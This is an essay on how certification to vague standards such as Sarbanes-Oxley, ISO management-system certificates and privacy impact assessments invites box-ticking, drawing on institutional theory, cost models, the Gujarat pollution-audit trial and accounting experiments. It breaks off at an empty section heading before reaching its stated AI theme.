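# Box-ticking in certification to vague standards, and what it implies for AI safety attestations

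## What is being signed: three certification regimes and their open-ended wording

Once a year, the chief executive of a US public company signs a filing in which management states whether the company's internal control is "effective". Internal control means the checks a company uses to keep its financial records accurate, such as having a second employee approve a payment or a clerk reconcile the bank balance with the ledger. A large company runs hundreds of these checks, many in offices the chief executive has never visited, so the chief executive knows about them mostly from other people's reports.

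An attestation is a signed statement that a company meets some requirement. The signer may be the company, one of its officers or an outside auditor. A requirement is a vague standard when its key word, such as "effective", "adequate" or "appropriate", leaves open what counts as meeting it. Legislators and standards bodies have relied on attestations to vague standards for decades in finance, manufacturing and data protection, and AI safety laws now do so too. People who study these regimes disagree about whether the signatures reduce risk or mainly produce files, templates and work for consultants. The answer depends largely on what exactly the signers attest to.

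### Sarbanes-Oxley and the word "effective"

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. In the wording of the U.S. Code (2010), they certify that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for internal controls, that they evaluated the "effectiveness" of those controls within the 90 days before the report, and that the report contains their conclusions. The knowledge qualifier applies only to the statements about the accounts. The statements about controls mostly concern what the officers did, so an officer who ran a poor evaluation and reported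 its conclusions has certified nothing false in those statements.

Section 404(a) adds a yearly report by management. The U.S. Code requires the report to state management's responsibility for an "adequate" control structure and to assess that structure's "effectiveness". The section defines neither word. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, supplied part of the meaning in a rule that bars management from calling its controls effective if they have even one material weakness (reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw). The first audit standard for these reports, printed in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), also equated effective control with the absence of material weaknesses. Under that standard, a weakness was material if it created "more than a remote likelihood" that a material error would go uncaught. The present test is a "reasonable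 possibility".

The definition of "effective" therefore depends on "material" and "reasonable", which need definitions of their own. Controls have to give "reasonable assurance" of reliable accounts, and the SEC's *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* traces that phrase to an older statute, where it means the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". In *SEC's Guidance to Management on Evaluating Internal Control*, the lawyer Posner (2007) highlights the SEC's remark that reasonableness does "not imply a single conclusion", so two careful management teams could look at the same controls and reach different answers, both within the rules. Management has a safer path for the evaluation itself, because the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial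 Reporting* offers its own approach as one way to satisfy the duty.

The standard still limits what management can report. A single serious flaw means management must state publicly that control is ineffective. Under staff guidance on the website of the accounting firm PwC, it may explain why, but it may not report that control is effective with certain exceptions.

Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits a company's accounts to attest also to management's assessment of the company's controls. The company pays the firm, but the board's audit committee, not management, hires it. Companies do not itemise the cost of the attestation, so the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, looked at companies that had just become subject to the requirement. Its report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found a median rise in audit fees of $219,000, or 13%, though the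 GAO does not treat the sample as representative.

Many companies are exempt from the auditor's attestation. According to *SOX Section 404 Compliance*, a guide from the consulting firm Crowe (Elggren and Mahoney, 2025), it is compulsory for companies with at least $700 million of shares in public hands, and for those with at least $75 million if their annual revenue reaches $100 million. Newly listed "emerging growth" companies can go without it for up to five years.

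On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold for mandatory auditor attestation to $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years as a reporting company. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka (2026), in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, say that almost 27% of all registrants would be newly exempt, and note that the SEC acknowledges that auditor attestation makes management's assessments more reliable. The law professor Georgiev (2026) objected in a comment letter that the proposal would exempt about 1,600 companies, 58% of those now covered. They would include GE Vernova, which has $144 billion of publicly held shares but has not been a separate company for long enough. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, relays a Financial Times report that accounting firms are trying to protect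 more than $400 million in fees. This interest is a reason to discount the firms' own claims about the value of their attestations, though it does not make the attestations worthless.

Section 906, a criminal provision, carries the heaviest penalties. Its text in the U.S. Code requires the two officers to certify that the periodic report "fully complies" with securities law and "fairly presents" the company's finances. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies while knowing that the report falls short faces up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, and one who does so willfully faces up to $5 million and 20 years. Section 906 does not mention internal control. A knowingly false control report might still expose an officer, because it forms part of the annual filing, but the prosecutor has to prove knowledge. That is hard when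 a word supports more than one reasonable conclusion. Section 304 does not require a criminal trial. If misconduct leads to a restatement (a correction of published accounts), the two officers must repay their bonuses and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the faulty filing.

### ISO certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates. Its best-known standards are for management systems. They prescribe how an organisation manages quality (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001) or AI (ISO/IEC 42001), but do not set a level of performance. An organisation must write a policy, set objectives, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. Senior managers must periodically review the system for its "suitability", "adequacy" and "effectiveness". The organisation picks its own objectives, so two factories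 with very different injury or defect rates can hold the same certificate.

A certification body, a firm that audits organisations against the standard, signs the certificate. Its auditors read the organisation's documents, visit the site and list "nonconformities", or departures from the standard. The organisation must correct major ones before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years with a shorter visit each year. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies, though some certification bodies operate without accreditation.

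The audited organisation chooses and pays the certification body, and there is no equivalent of the audit committee between the managers under review and the firm that reviews them. False statements also carry lighter penalties than under Sarbanes-Oxley. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and a deceived customer can sue under ordinary contract or fraud law, but the standards create no offence.

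### Privacy impact assessments

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a written analysis of a project's privacy risks and the measures against them. Section 208 of the US E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete one before they build or buy a system that handles information about identifiable people. The assessment must be "commensurate" with the size of the system, the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm from a leak. The agency writes and funds the assessment itself, its own chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews it, and the agency publishes it where practicable. Section 208 sets no penalty for an empty assessment.

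Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to private companies. It requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. According to *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner, European regulators reduced "high risk" to ten criteria, such as sensitive data, vulnerable people or systematic monitoring. As a rule of thumb, a project that meets two of them needs an assessment. If a company's project meets two but the company still sees no high risk, it should write down why.

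By law, the contents must include at least a description of the processing, an assessment of its "necessity and proportionality", an assessment of the risks, and the measures "envisaged" to address the risks and to demonstrate compliance. Because the measures need only be envisaged, a company may never build them. The Irish guide also advises the project team to integrate the measures into the project, but this step goes beyond the legal minimum.

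The team running the project normally does the assessment. If the organisation has a data protection officer, who is an employee or a paid contractor, that officer must give advice. The company must tell the regulator about the project only if high risks remain after the planned safeguards. The company judges this itself, so a team that rates its own safeguards as sufficient also avoids an outside review. A company that neglects Article 35 risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No individual has to sign at personal risk, whereas California now requires an executive to submit a privacy attestation under penalty of perjury.

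### From a control owner's initials to the chief executive's signature

Suppose an employee at one subsidiary, called the control owner, compares each day's card receipts with the ledger. One morning she finds three differences, explains two, and signs the form despite being unsure about the third. Elggren and Mahoney advise companies to give control owners templates, so that the checks are consistent and someone else can repeat them, and to store the forms as evidence. The form shows that she did the comparison, but it doesn't record her doubt unless it has a space for one.

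A tester then checks a sample of instances to see whether someone performed, documented, reviewed and approved each one. The Crowe guide suggests 25 instances for a daily control and two or three for a monthly or quarterly one. Sampling catches missing forms well but is weaker at catching rarer failures. If a control fails on one day in twenty, 25 days picked at random will show no failure roughly a quarter of the time. Sampling is weaker still at judging quality, because a careful comparison and a hurried one can end with the same initials on the form.

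Many companies also collect sub-certifications, which are signed statements from the heads of departments and subsidiaries that, as far as they know, the controls in their area work and they have reported any problems. Section 302 does not require these, but they give the two officers something to rely on. A finance director answerable for forty controls may sign a single page that does not show which control came closest to failing. The phrase "as far as I know" also weakens the assurance further each time it is repeated. Every manager in the chain can sign honestly and the conclusion at the top can still be wrong, if the person who knew of the problem did not pass it on.

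At head office, staff rank the known deficiencies by severity. Section 302 requires the officers to tell the auditors and the audit committee about every significant deficiency, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls. Investors see only the material weaknesses, if there are any, and a conclusion on whether the controls are effective.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, since no investor could read the logs of several hundred controls. The chain may also pass information upward that senior signers would not otherwise get. A manager who would keep quiet in a meeting may refuse to sign a false page, and the signed page is later proof of who vouched for what. It is not possible to tell from the wording alone which effect is larger. However, no amount of diligence lower in the chain can rule out override of the controls by the people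 who sign at the top, who are best placed to do it. The 2004 audit standard lists collusion and "improper management override" among the inherent limits of internal control.

### Steps, results and undemanding words

A process attestation states that certain steps were taken. Examples are "I evaluated the controls" and a certificate that a factory runs a management system. "The accounts fairly present the company's finances" is a claim about a result, and later events can show it to be wrong. A statement that controls are "effective" is harder to classify, because it sounds like a claim about a result, but regulators define internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance. Accounts can be wrong even when controls are effective, for example if two employees collude. Ineffective controls do not always lead to errors in the accounts either, because a material weakness requires only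 the possibility of an uncaught error. A restatement is therefore evidence against an earlier claim that controls were effective, but it does not prove the signer wrong.

Vague wording is a different fault from wording that is precise but requires little, and the two need different repairs. The section 302 statement that the officer "has reviewed the report" is fairly clear, and an officer can satisfy it in an afternoon. "Effective" is vague but can require a great deal, since a single material weakness rules it out. Sharper drafting helps when nobody can tell what a word requires, but it only makes a clear, slight requirement easier to meet.

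Critics of all three regimes fear ritual compliance, in which people produce documents and procedures that show compliance without reducing the risk these are meant to address. This differs from fraud because every form may be genuine and every signer sincere. A thick file does not prove ritual compliance, since careful work also produces paperwork. A researcher has to show both that the paperwork exists and that the risk is no lower than it would have been without it, which is much harder to show.

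Researchers have studied box-ticking in several ways. In experiments, auditors or volunteers judge the same case under different wording or with a different signature line, which isolates a cause, though in an artificial task with little at stake. Researchers have also used Sarbanes-Oxley filings to link real control reports to later restatements, but exempt companies differ from covered ones in size and much else. Other studies compare injuries, pollution or survival at certified and uncertified firms, but well-run firms are probably more likely to seek certificates. Interviews and site visits show how staff fill in the files, but only at a few places that may not be typical. Reviews of published privacy assessments cover what the writers wrote but seldom show what they changed. Disaster inquiries can trace how a certificate came to be wrong, but they cannot give a failure rate because certificates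 that held up are not investigated.

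## Theories of why vague duties produce paperwork, and why they might not

Sociologists were explaining ritual compliance twenty-five years before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why schools, hospitals and companies keep adding departments, policies and procedures that nobody can show to help the work. They thought that organisations need this structure to look competent to the people who fund, license and sue them, as well as to coordinate their staff, which was the usual explanation at the time. Laws, professions and public opinion determine what a proper organisation should have, such as a safety department, and a company without one looks negligent whatever its accident record. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations "myths", meaning beliefs, true or false, that people take for granted without checking them against results.

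Their smallest example is a No Smoking sign, which a company needs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces it. Another is the statistical analysis attached to a business plan. Perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes the analysis, but if the plan fails, the managers can use it to show investors that they acted prudently. Staff write an attestation file before anything has gone wrong, and the company can use it afterwards in the same way.

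Meyer and Rowan use the term "decoupling" for how organisations handle the mismatch between general rules and particular work. A required curriculum may not suit a school's pupils, and enforcing it strictly would mostly create a public record of the school's failures. So the school keeps the curriculum on paper, lets teachers do what the class needs and avoids checking closely how the two differ. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this because they find it safer to accept a credential at face value than to inspect. If this is right, a word like "adequate" may stay in a statute because its vagueness suits both inspectors and the organisations they inspect.

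In Meyer and Rowan's theory, ceremony matters most where outsiders cannot judge an organisation's output, as with schools. It matters less where they can, as with cars, which a customer or a government can inspect one by one. Meyer and Rowan also leave open whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. Staff who have publicly committed to a policy may work behind the scenes to put it into practice, and the confidence this creates is, in their words, "in no way fraudulent". Their article offers propositions and ideas for testing them, but no data.

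In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) focuses on the inspectors. He argues that politicians wanted accountability from more and more institutions and used audits to get it, although audits could not deliver all that people expected of them. An auditor cannot watch every lesson or retrace every payment, so auditors instead check whether the organisation has a system for checking itself. This made internal control, once a private matter for managers, a public one. The organisation in turn rearranges its work to leave evidence an auditor can use. The tester who samples 25 signed forms for a daily control is doing this kind of audit, and a company that knows about the sample has a reason to put its effort into the forms.

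Critics asked how such effects persist inside an organisation. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers by pointing to his later model of how audit trails form. The paper presenting that model, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), also holds that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even add to them. His theory therefore explains why records multiply but leaves open whether they crowd out good work or support it.

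### How a company's procedure becomes the legal standard

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion and other traits, but it does not clearly define "discrimination". The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers filled that gap. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, her 1992 article names three features of a law that let the organisations it regulates decide what it means: ambiguous wording, a focus on procedures and weak enforcement. The E-Government Act's requirement that US federal agencies write privacy assessments has all three, and there is no penalty for writing an empty one.

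Employers responded to the Civil Rights Act with equal-opportunity offices, anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures. When one employer's procedure survived a lawsuit, or was never challenged in one, others copied it. Lawyers and judges then began to treat having such a procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) calls this loop "legal endogeneity", because the law takes its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to govern. It found that judges were most likely to accept procedures in this way when the employee had little power and when the case turned on something the judge could not observe, such as the employer's intent. Whether several hundred financial controls are effective is about as hard to observe as intent.

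Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 to see what this deference correlates with. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated a procedure as evidence of fairness without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. They illustrate the second kind with a harassment case from 2000. The company's policy required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem with the reporting line but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

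Each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The fall was about 70% for each procedure that a judge examined and found adequate, so an employer gained almost as much from an unexamined procedure. Deference also became more common in federal trial courts, rising from 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from none of the sampled opinions before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

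These figures do not establish that deference decided the cases. A judge might decide for the employer first and mention the procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues reply that the association was just as strong in a subset of cases where the law forbade judges to draw inferences against the employee, and that it was stronger among liberal judges, who generally favour employees, than among conservative ones. Both findings make deliberate rationalising less likely, but they do not rule out the simpler possibility that an employee with a weak case brings little evidence against the procedure, so the judge has nothing to examine and the employee loses anyway.

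The same article cites earlier research that complicates the gloomy reading. Some employers had signed agreements with the government that set numerical goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and these did raise the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. It seems to have mattered whether somebody could later hold the company to a figure.

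### A skipped procedure and a useless one

Meyer and Rowan described a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation adopts a rule but staff do something else. Bromley and Powell (2012) added a gap between means and ends, where staff follow the rule faithfully but it does not produce the intended result. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, treat the policy–practice gap as the "classic" notion in a field that has since moved towards the means–ends gap.

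Suppose a company requires an employee to compare each day's card receipts with the ledger and initial a form. If she initials it without checking, her practice doesn't match the policy. But she could check every line each morning, as the policy requires, and the company would still lose money if a colleague were stealing through an account that nobody reconciles.

Bromley and Powell argue that the means–ends gap has become the more common and more consequential of the two. As outsiders demand more transparency, organisations find it harder to leave a policy unimplemented, so they carry it out whether or not it helps. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, adds that this gap prevails where practices, causes and performance are all hard to understand, and uses voluntary sustainability standards as his example. Interviews and site visits can show that a procedure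 was skipped, but detecting a useless procedure requires data on outcomes such as injuries, leaks or errors.

### When a file is cheaper than a repair

Economists begin with a signer who cares only about cost. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, published the model that later writers on uncertain standards start from, and Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, had set out its mathematics in a working paper. In a simplified form, a company chooses its level of care, *e*, to minimise

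*c(e) + p(e) × D*

where *c(e)* is the cost of the care, *p(e)* is the probability of liability and *D* is the penalty. If liability arises only after something goes wrong, *p(e)* is the chance of a failure multiplied by the chance of blame once a failure has happened.

If a standard is clear and set at the right level, a company takes exactly the care it requires, because it is then not liable for accidents. A vague standard leaves the company unsure what a court will accept, which has two opposite effects. The company may escape liability even if it is careless, which weakens its incentive to take care. But each extra bit of care also improves its chance of escaping liability altogether, which strengthens that incentive beyond what the effect on accidents would justify.

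Suppose an accident would do $10m of damage, which a company must pay for if a court blames it, and a precaution would cut the risk of an accident from 10% to 9%. The precaution is worth $100,000 to society. If the company believes the maximum risk a court will tolerate is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%, then at a 10% risk it has a 50% chance of being blamed after an accident and an expected payment of $500,000. At a 9% risk, the chance of blame is 40% and the expected payment is $360,000. The precaution saves the company $140,000, so it would spend up to that much on it, which is more than the precaution is worth to society. If the company instead believes the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 40%, the precaution saves it only $47,500, so it would not spend $50,000 on it.

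Calfee and Craswell show that a company may take too much care even when a court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Too little care is most likely when the right level of care removes almost all of the risk, because the company then has little expected damage left to avoid paying for. Risk aversion makes too much care more likely. An executive who could go to prison is probably more risk-averse than a company with thousands of shareholders, so requiring personal signatures should also make too much care more likely.

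However, Calfee and Craswell treat care as a single quantity, so anything that makes accidents less likely also makes a court less likely to find fault. A company that signs an attestation can pursue these effects separately, making repairs to reduce the chance of failure or compiling documentation to reduce the chance of blame.

An invented example shows how paperwork can save a company more money than a repair. The company faces a $10m penalty if a failure happens and it is blamed. The chance of failure is 10%, and the chance of blame after a failure is 50%, so the expected penalty is 10% × 50% × $10m, or $0.50m. A repair costs $0.2m and halves the chance of failure. A file of assessments and sign-offs costs $0.1m and cuts the chance of blame to 20%, without changing the chance of failure. The last column of the table adds an inspector, who ensures that the file lowers the chance of blame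 only if the company has made the repair.

| What the company buys | Total expected cost | Total expected cost with the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0.50m | $0.50m |
| Repair only | $0.45m | $0.45m |
| File only | $0.30m | $0.60m |
| Repair and file | $0.40m | $0.40m |

Without an inspector, the company writes the file and skips the repair, so the chance of a failure stays at 10%. If files did not exist, it would make the repair, because the repair costs $0.2m and would cut the expected penalty by $0.25m. Once the file is in place, the same repair cuts the expected penalty by only $0.10m.

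With these figures, a higher penalty leads the company to make the repair only if it exceeds $20m. The company buys nothing if the penalty is below about $3.3m, the file alone if it is between that and $20m, and both the file and the repair if it is higher. The company would also make the repair if the file were less persuasive. For example, if the file cut the chance of blame only to 40%, the repair alone would be the cheapest choice.

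With the inspector, the company does best to buy both. This holds even if the inspector misses some missing repairs. If the chance of blame goes back up to 50% only when a missing repair is caught, the company still prefers to make the repair as long as the inspector catches its absence more than one time in three. But the example assumes that the repair works. If the repair is useless, an inspector who confirms that the company made it closes the gap between policy and practice but not the gap between means and ends.

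### The case for vague duties

Despite these problems, a vague duty is often the best a regulator can offer. Telling every firm which equipment to install requires knowing what works in each plant, and setting a limit on results requires measuring them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a third approach, in which the law requires firms to plan for a public goal but lets them choose the means. This makes most sense where firms differ widely, results are hard to measure and firms know far more about their own hazards than the regulator does. The staff of a meat plant, for example, know which conveyor is hard to clean. A national rule about conveyors would miss that problem, but a duty to find and control the plant's own sources of contamination might catch it.

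Coglianese and Lazer drew on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and they consider the approach effective under suitable conditions. They think regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, because a plan on file is not enough. They also think the ambiguity over what counts as "good management" makes the relationship between regulator and firm closer than it is under other rules. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, likewise describe a government that directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge whether they do so adequately.

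So defenders of this approach assume something like the inspector in the example, and much of their disagreement with the sociologists is about how often such an inspector exists. But the regulator chose the approach because it knew less than the firm, and that same ignorance makes it hard to tell a good plan from one that is only well written. An inspector can confirm that the plant cleans the conveyor without knowing whether the conveyor was the main danger.

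Another argument for vague wording is that precise rules are easier to evade. Before Enron collapsed, US accounting practice let a company keep certain partnerships off its balance sheet if outside investors put up equity of at least 3% of the partnership's assets. Enron designed partnerships to meet that threshold. A looser test, such as whether the partnership was truly independent of Enron, would have been harder to get around, but also harder for an honest accountant to apply. Uncertainty about what a rule allows may also lead a cautious company to stay well within it, so the excess care in Craswell and Calfee's model could be useful. Experimenters have since tested both arguments on accountants and executives.

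Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clarity and will accept less favourable rules to get it. One would expect these companies to defend vagueness if it mostly let them off lightly. They attribute the lobbying to the fact that greater uncertainty changes a company's best level of care only slightly, up or down, while the added chance of a regulator's disapproval costs it money directly. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), uncertainty does this harm when enforcement is targeted, so that larger departures from the law are more likely to draw action. Few regulators pursue empty privacy assessments or management-system certificates in this way, so companies may mind vagueness less there than in securities or tax law.

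*Probabilistic Compliance* supports precise rules more clearly than Craswell and Calfee's model does. In its legal analysis, less uncertainty tends to lead companies to take more compliant positions. That supports clear rules where the drafter knows what to require, but if the drafter picks the wrong requirement, a clear rule only leads more companies to meet it.

### Where the predictions differ

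All of these accounts are consistent with thick files, but they part ways over several other things that researchers can observe.

If Meyer and Rowan are right, a signature should be a better guide to the underlying risk where outsiders eventually see the results. Injuries and misstated accounts tend to be discovered, whereas nobody may ever trace a privacy harm back to the system that caused it. Financial control reports and workplace safety certificates should therefore be more reliable than privacy assessments.

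If Edelman is right that companies copy whatever survived the last legal challenge, their files should grow more alike even when their risks differ, and judges and regulators should become more willing to accept them. Coglianese and Lazer's argument depends on firms using knowledge that only they have. If firms do use it, two plants with different hazards should produce plans that differ in substance, and both should have fewer accidents than similar plants under no such duty.

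If the cost model is right and the inspector looks at the repair itself, tougher inspection should move money from files to repairs. If Power is right, much of the response will probably be better evidence for the inspector. If Bromley and Powell are right, staff will probably follow the procedure more faithfully, but the accident rate will stay about the same. With the example's figures, higher penalties without better inspection should at first lead only to better files, and to repairs only once the penalty is very large.

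If vagueness causes the paperwork, a more precise duty should lead companies to produce less of it and take more real care. But if precise rules invite evasion, many companies should end up only just complying.

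## Experiments on auditors, signatures and the precision of standards

A company that hires its own inspector can pick one who will accept paperwork in place of a repair. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much that choice matters. They ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

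### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court ordered yearly pollution audits in 1996, because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the audit firm, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Each team needed four members with relevant science or engineering degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

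Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Visiting a textile plant and sampling it properly cost roughly $800, so Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often reported readings they had never taken. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Because the regulator ignored the audits, industry then went to court to abolish them, but lost.

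The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, to a new auditing system. They also chose these plants' auditors at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to re-test a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The quarter of auditors whose readings were furthest from the re-tests earned $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

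Late in the second year, the colleges also re-tested a sample of plants under the old system. For particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit, but 59% of the re-tests exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-tests. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

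Critics of precise rules expect companies to cluster just within the limit. In Gujarat, the reported emissions did, but the plants' real emissions were spread widely on both sides of it. Auditors who made up numbers apparently chose ones that complied without standing out.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system, so better auditors joining the trial cannot explain the change. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particulate readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-tests.

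About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28% for air and water pollutants together. The fall in water pollution was clear, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extreme readings under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe that the extreme readings were real.

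The regulator's use of penalties probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. A truthful report therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties. The economists' cost model also predicts this pattern, because better inspection makes a repair worthwhile only where the penalty is large enough.

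The treated plants all got the changes together, so the trial cannot show which ones made auditors more accurate, but it offers clues. Reported pollution at these plants jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently faced a re-test also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they suspected re-tests there too. The higher fee alone would probably have achieved little, because it was only about $420 above the old average, while doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more. An auditor who expected no check would usually have earned more by inventing the readings.

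Gujarat nevertheless adopted the package without its re-tests. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the trial, the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. By 2019, officials were still scrutinising the reports, but nobody was repeating the measurements at the plants. India's environment ministry issued national rules in August 2025 that also assign auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that under these rules a government officer's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's, and nobody has to publish the audits. The officer's check could replace the re-tests only if the officer samples the waste water rather than just reading the file. The trial did not estimate how well random assignment works without re-tests.

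Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the full package at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they count only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

Because Gujarat's limits were numbers, the trial isolates the effect of auditors' incentives and does not test vagueness. The numbers also made the accuracy bonus possible, since the researchers could base it on the gap between the auditor's reading and the re-test. Under a vague standard, if one auditor calls a company's risk management "adequate" and a second disagrees, the first may have been lenient, or the two may have understood the word differently. Paying auditors from a common fund would still weaken their reason to please the client, but it would be much harder to tell which auditors had been lenient.

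### Precise and imprecise accounting standards

Laboratory studies of accounting standards vary how the standards are worded. They can therefore test whether a precise threshold, like the 3% rule that Enron designed its partnerships to meet, is easier to get around than a looser standard.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked chief financial officers to make reporting decisions in two experiments. The experiments varied the precision of the standard and the strength of the company's audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. Officers who applied the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning to choose the accounting treatment that made the company look better. They also agreed with one another more. A strong audit committee made officers less aggressive under the more precise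 standard but made no difference under the less precise one, perhaps because those officers were already being cautious.

A precise rule gives a finance director a target and a defence, because any figure that meets the rule is allowed. Without a precise threshold, each step towards a more flattering figure is a little harder to defend to an auditor, a regulator or a court, much as in Craswell and Calfee's model.

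People who prepare or audit accounts also worry about being judged in hindsight. *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* tests a common fear among US auditors, that less precise standards will lead others to second-guess their judgements and sue them more. The fear has some logic. *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016) argues that jurors think a precise standard limits an auditor's control over what the accounts show, which would make the auditor harder to blame.

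Kadous and Mercer (2012), in *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor?*, tested whether jurors are harsher on auditors under vague standards. They had 749 mock jurors decide whether an auditor was at fault. For the same client accounts, some jurors were given a precise standard and others an imprecise one. The experiment also varied how aggressive the accounts were and how they compared with usual practice in the client's industry. The table shows how verdicts under the imprecise standard differed from those under the precise one.

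| The client's accounts | Compared with industry practice | Verdicts against the auditor under the imprecise standard |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive enough to break the precise rule | In line | Fewer, with the strongest effect here |
| Aggressive enough to break the precise rule | More aggressive | Fewer |
| Milder, and within the precise rule | More aggressive | More |
| Milder, and within the precise rule | In line | No increase |

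Auditors were thus right to fear vague wording in only one of the four situations, where the client had followed the precise rule but reported more aggressively than its competitors. Auditors who allowed aggressive reporting did better under the vague standard, especially if the rest of the industry reported the same way. *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* reports a similar split. Participants second-guessed auditors more under the imprecise standard when the client had reported conservatively, and less when the auditor had allowed aggressive reporting.

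The finance chiefs' caution may therefore rest partly on a mistaken belief about juries, and it could fade as they learn what juries accept. It could also fade across a whole industry at once, because under a vague standard, competitors that loosen their accounts together can each cite the others' practice in their defence. Edelman described much the same process among US employers, where courts came to define fair treatment by the procedures employers had in common.

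Company accounts offer some support for the experiment on finance chiefs. *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024) examined the US move to ASC 606, a revenue standard that relies more on principles, and found a significant improvement in accounting quality. But US public companies all had to switch at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new standard from the effects of other changes in those years.

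These results may not carry over to other vague duties. If caution under vague standards comes from fear of being second-guessed, there is little reason to expect it in a privacy assessment that nobody is likely to check.

### Whether signing makes people honest

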